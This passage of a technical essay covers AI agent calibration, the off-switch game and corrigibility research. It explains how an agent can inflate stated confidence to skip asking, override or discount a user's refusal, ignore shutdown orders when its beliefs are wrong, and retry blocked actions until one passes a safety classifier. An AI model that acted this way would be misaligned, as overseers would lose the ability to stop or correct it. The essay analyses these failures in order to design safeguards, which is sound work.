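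Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, the agent commits to handing over every task below the threshold, and something outside the agent enforces this. Enforcing it by checking outcomes is slow. By their formula, 267 outcomes are enough to detect an agent that reports 0.95 when $p$ is 0.80, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In the second, the confidence score comes from a separate critic whose incentives don't depend on whether the action goes ahead.

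### Whether training shifts stated confidence

To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answer 100 questions many times, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words. A program then picked one of up to 32 answers per question, using a payoff that combined the Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The Brier score was 41% worse with the largest bonus than with no bonus. On questions the model usually got wrong, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 (the threshold) and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models gave similar results.

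The program added the bonus itself, so this result mostly confirms that selection favours what the payoff rewards. The model never changed, and Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training would teach an agent to exaggerate in the same way. When they tried to use the model's stated confidence instead, 93% of the selected answers came with a confidence of 1.0 and the rest with 0.95, whether or not they were right, which hints at how poor such reports can be.

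There is better evidence that training for task reward alone affects confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on correctness often makes calibration worse, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Adding a calibration score to the reward greatly improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on types of question absent from the training data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training with a calibration reward works less well if the model initially states nearly the same high confidence every time, because it then rarely tries other values. Teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence values before this training improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

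The weight on calibration matters too. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer minus $\lambda$ times the squared error of the stated confidence. An honest model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$
p-\lambda p(1-p).
$$

With $\lambda=1$ the expected reward equals $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more. With $\lambda=2$ and $p=0.3$ it is $-0.12$, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of damage in practice. Models trained with badly designed rewards were less accurate than models trained on correctness alone, mainly on harder questions.

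### The off-switch game

Instead of forcing an agent to ask, a designer could try to build one that wants to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed when this would work. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. The argument that it should let the person decide has four premises:

1. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person.
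2. It doesn't know whether the action would be good or bad for them.
3. The person does know, and stops the action exactly when it would be bad.
4. Letting the person decide costs nothing.

Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for not acting. Letting the person decide gives the robot the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its advantage over the robot's best alternative is

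$$
\Delta=\min\bigl\{\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\bigr\},
$$

which is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

For a deletion that gains 10 if the user wants it and loses 20 if not, $\Delta$ is the smaller of $10p$ and $20(1-p)$. It is 4 when $p$ is 0.80, 1 when $p$ is 0.95 and 0.2 when $p$ is 0.99. If a question costs 1, the agent should stop asking at 0.95, the same threshold as in the cost rule. The agent's reason to ask disappears as its confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified.

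If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the agent can have a reason not to ask even when questions are free. Suppose the user refuses a tenth of the deletions they want. Asking then loses $0.1\times10p=p$ on average and prevents a loss of $20(1-p)$, so the agent does better by acting without asking once $p$ passes 0.952. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use.

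*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if each of them sees things the other doesn't. For example, an agent that has read every file in a folder might discount a refusal from a user who has seen only the folder's name.

### When the agent's model of the person is wrong

The argument also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the person are sound. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer what a person values from the person's orders. If the person makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than one that follows every order. But if the model leaves out features the person cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features,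 the robot obeys more often than it needs to, which is safer.

Suppose the user approves deleting generated files unless a colleague still needs them, and the agent's model has no feature for whether a colleague needs a file. If the agent assumes that the user sometimes answers carelessly, it can treat every refusal as a mistake. More answers then make it more certain that the user wants generated files deleted, and it stops asking.

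Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order at first and checks how often its model would have led it to follow them anyway. If the model does badly, the robot stays obedient. In simulations with ten trial orders, this removed much of the harm from missing features without reducing the benefit of a correct model.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this isn't enough. In his example, one action is equally likely to be worth 2 or $-50$ to the person, and another is always worth 1. In 10% of cases a programming error flips a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes that action even if the person orders it to shut down, because it sees no reason to obey. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time and contributes $-2.5$ to the average result, which no strategy by the person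 can make up for.

The theorem about off switches doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Carey also describes an agent that passes the test for missing features and still fails. The person always picks the better of two actions, but the agent's software treats them as the same action and always performs the worse one. A tidying agent that recorded "move to Trash" and "delete permanently" as the same action would predict all the user's choices correctly but permanently delete every file it removed.

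Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that a confident agent would be worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, an agent that is certain of their preferences won't keep its off switch. This supports giving the agent uncertainty, but it doesn't show how to make that uncertainty cover the agent's actual mistakes.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module whose code people can check and which works even when the rest of the system is wrong. In his example, building in obedience to the shutdown command raises the best achievable average from below zero to 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the situation in which the person can stop it if it can, so the designer also has to remove the incentive to get around the module. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to do this by giving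 the agent several separate goals in strict order of priority, so that its deference doesn't depend on being uncertain about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, and treats oversight as a limited resource to allocate.

The operating system could require the user to click to confirm before a file-tidying agent permanently deletes anything. This rule is simple enough to check, and it works whatever the preference model's confidence score is.

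### Keeping the score honest

A separate gate removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate, since the agent's own report no longer decides whether an action goes ahead. Claude Code's classifier partly achieves this by not seeing the agent's explanations. But the critic's estimates have to be very accurate near the threshold. An error of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score, yet with a threshold of 0.999 it can let through an action that should have scored 0.979, where the expected loss for irreplaceable files is 21 times the loss from asking a question.

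Separation also doesn't stop an agent from searching for an action the gate will allow. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, and Claude Code returns to the user after three blocks in a row. If an agent tried three different overeager actions and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a blocked agent often finds a harmless alternative. Even so, the miss rate for single actions can understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

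Lower-bound scores make the search more cautious. Before comparing plans, the agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, such as two standard deviations of an ensemble's predictions. If the good plans score $0.97\pm0.005$ and the bad ones $0.99\pm0.05$, their lower bounds are 0.96 and 0.89, and the agent picks a good plan. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this kind of pessimistic selection has advantages over best-of-$N$ in a simplified setting. However, if every member of the ensemble overrates the same plans, the bad ones might score $0.99\pm0.005$, and the agent would pick a bad plan. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors, and the safety proofs for pessimistic agents rule them out only by assuming that the right model is among those the agent considers.

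The most direct remedy is to test calibration on the actions the agent selects. In the example of the 100 plans, a random sample of everything the agent considered would show 98% approval, but the user would refuse the first plan it selected. If the user refused none of 59 selected plans, a designer could be 95% sure that the user would approve at least 95% of such plans. Testing on held-out portions of the original data cannot replace this test. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on such data, but whose top choice has no benefit because it lies where data are sparse and the model's assumptions are wrong.

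The designer has to repeat the test whenever the agent starts to compare more plans or learns from new answers, since either can change which plans score highest. Limiting the search is often easier. For each reward model that looked unsafe, Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum number of answers to compare, and checked that limit on the other half. In the six combinations with bad top scores, these limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. A rule that didn't always take the top answer raised accuracy by almost as much. The tidying agent could pick at random among the plans that score above 0.95, which would cut its chance of choosing a bad one from 100% to 2%.
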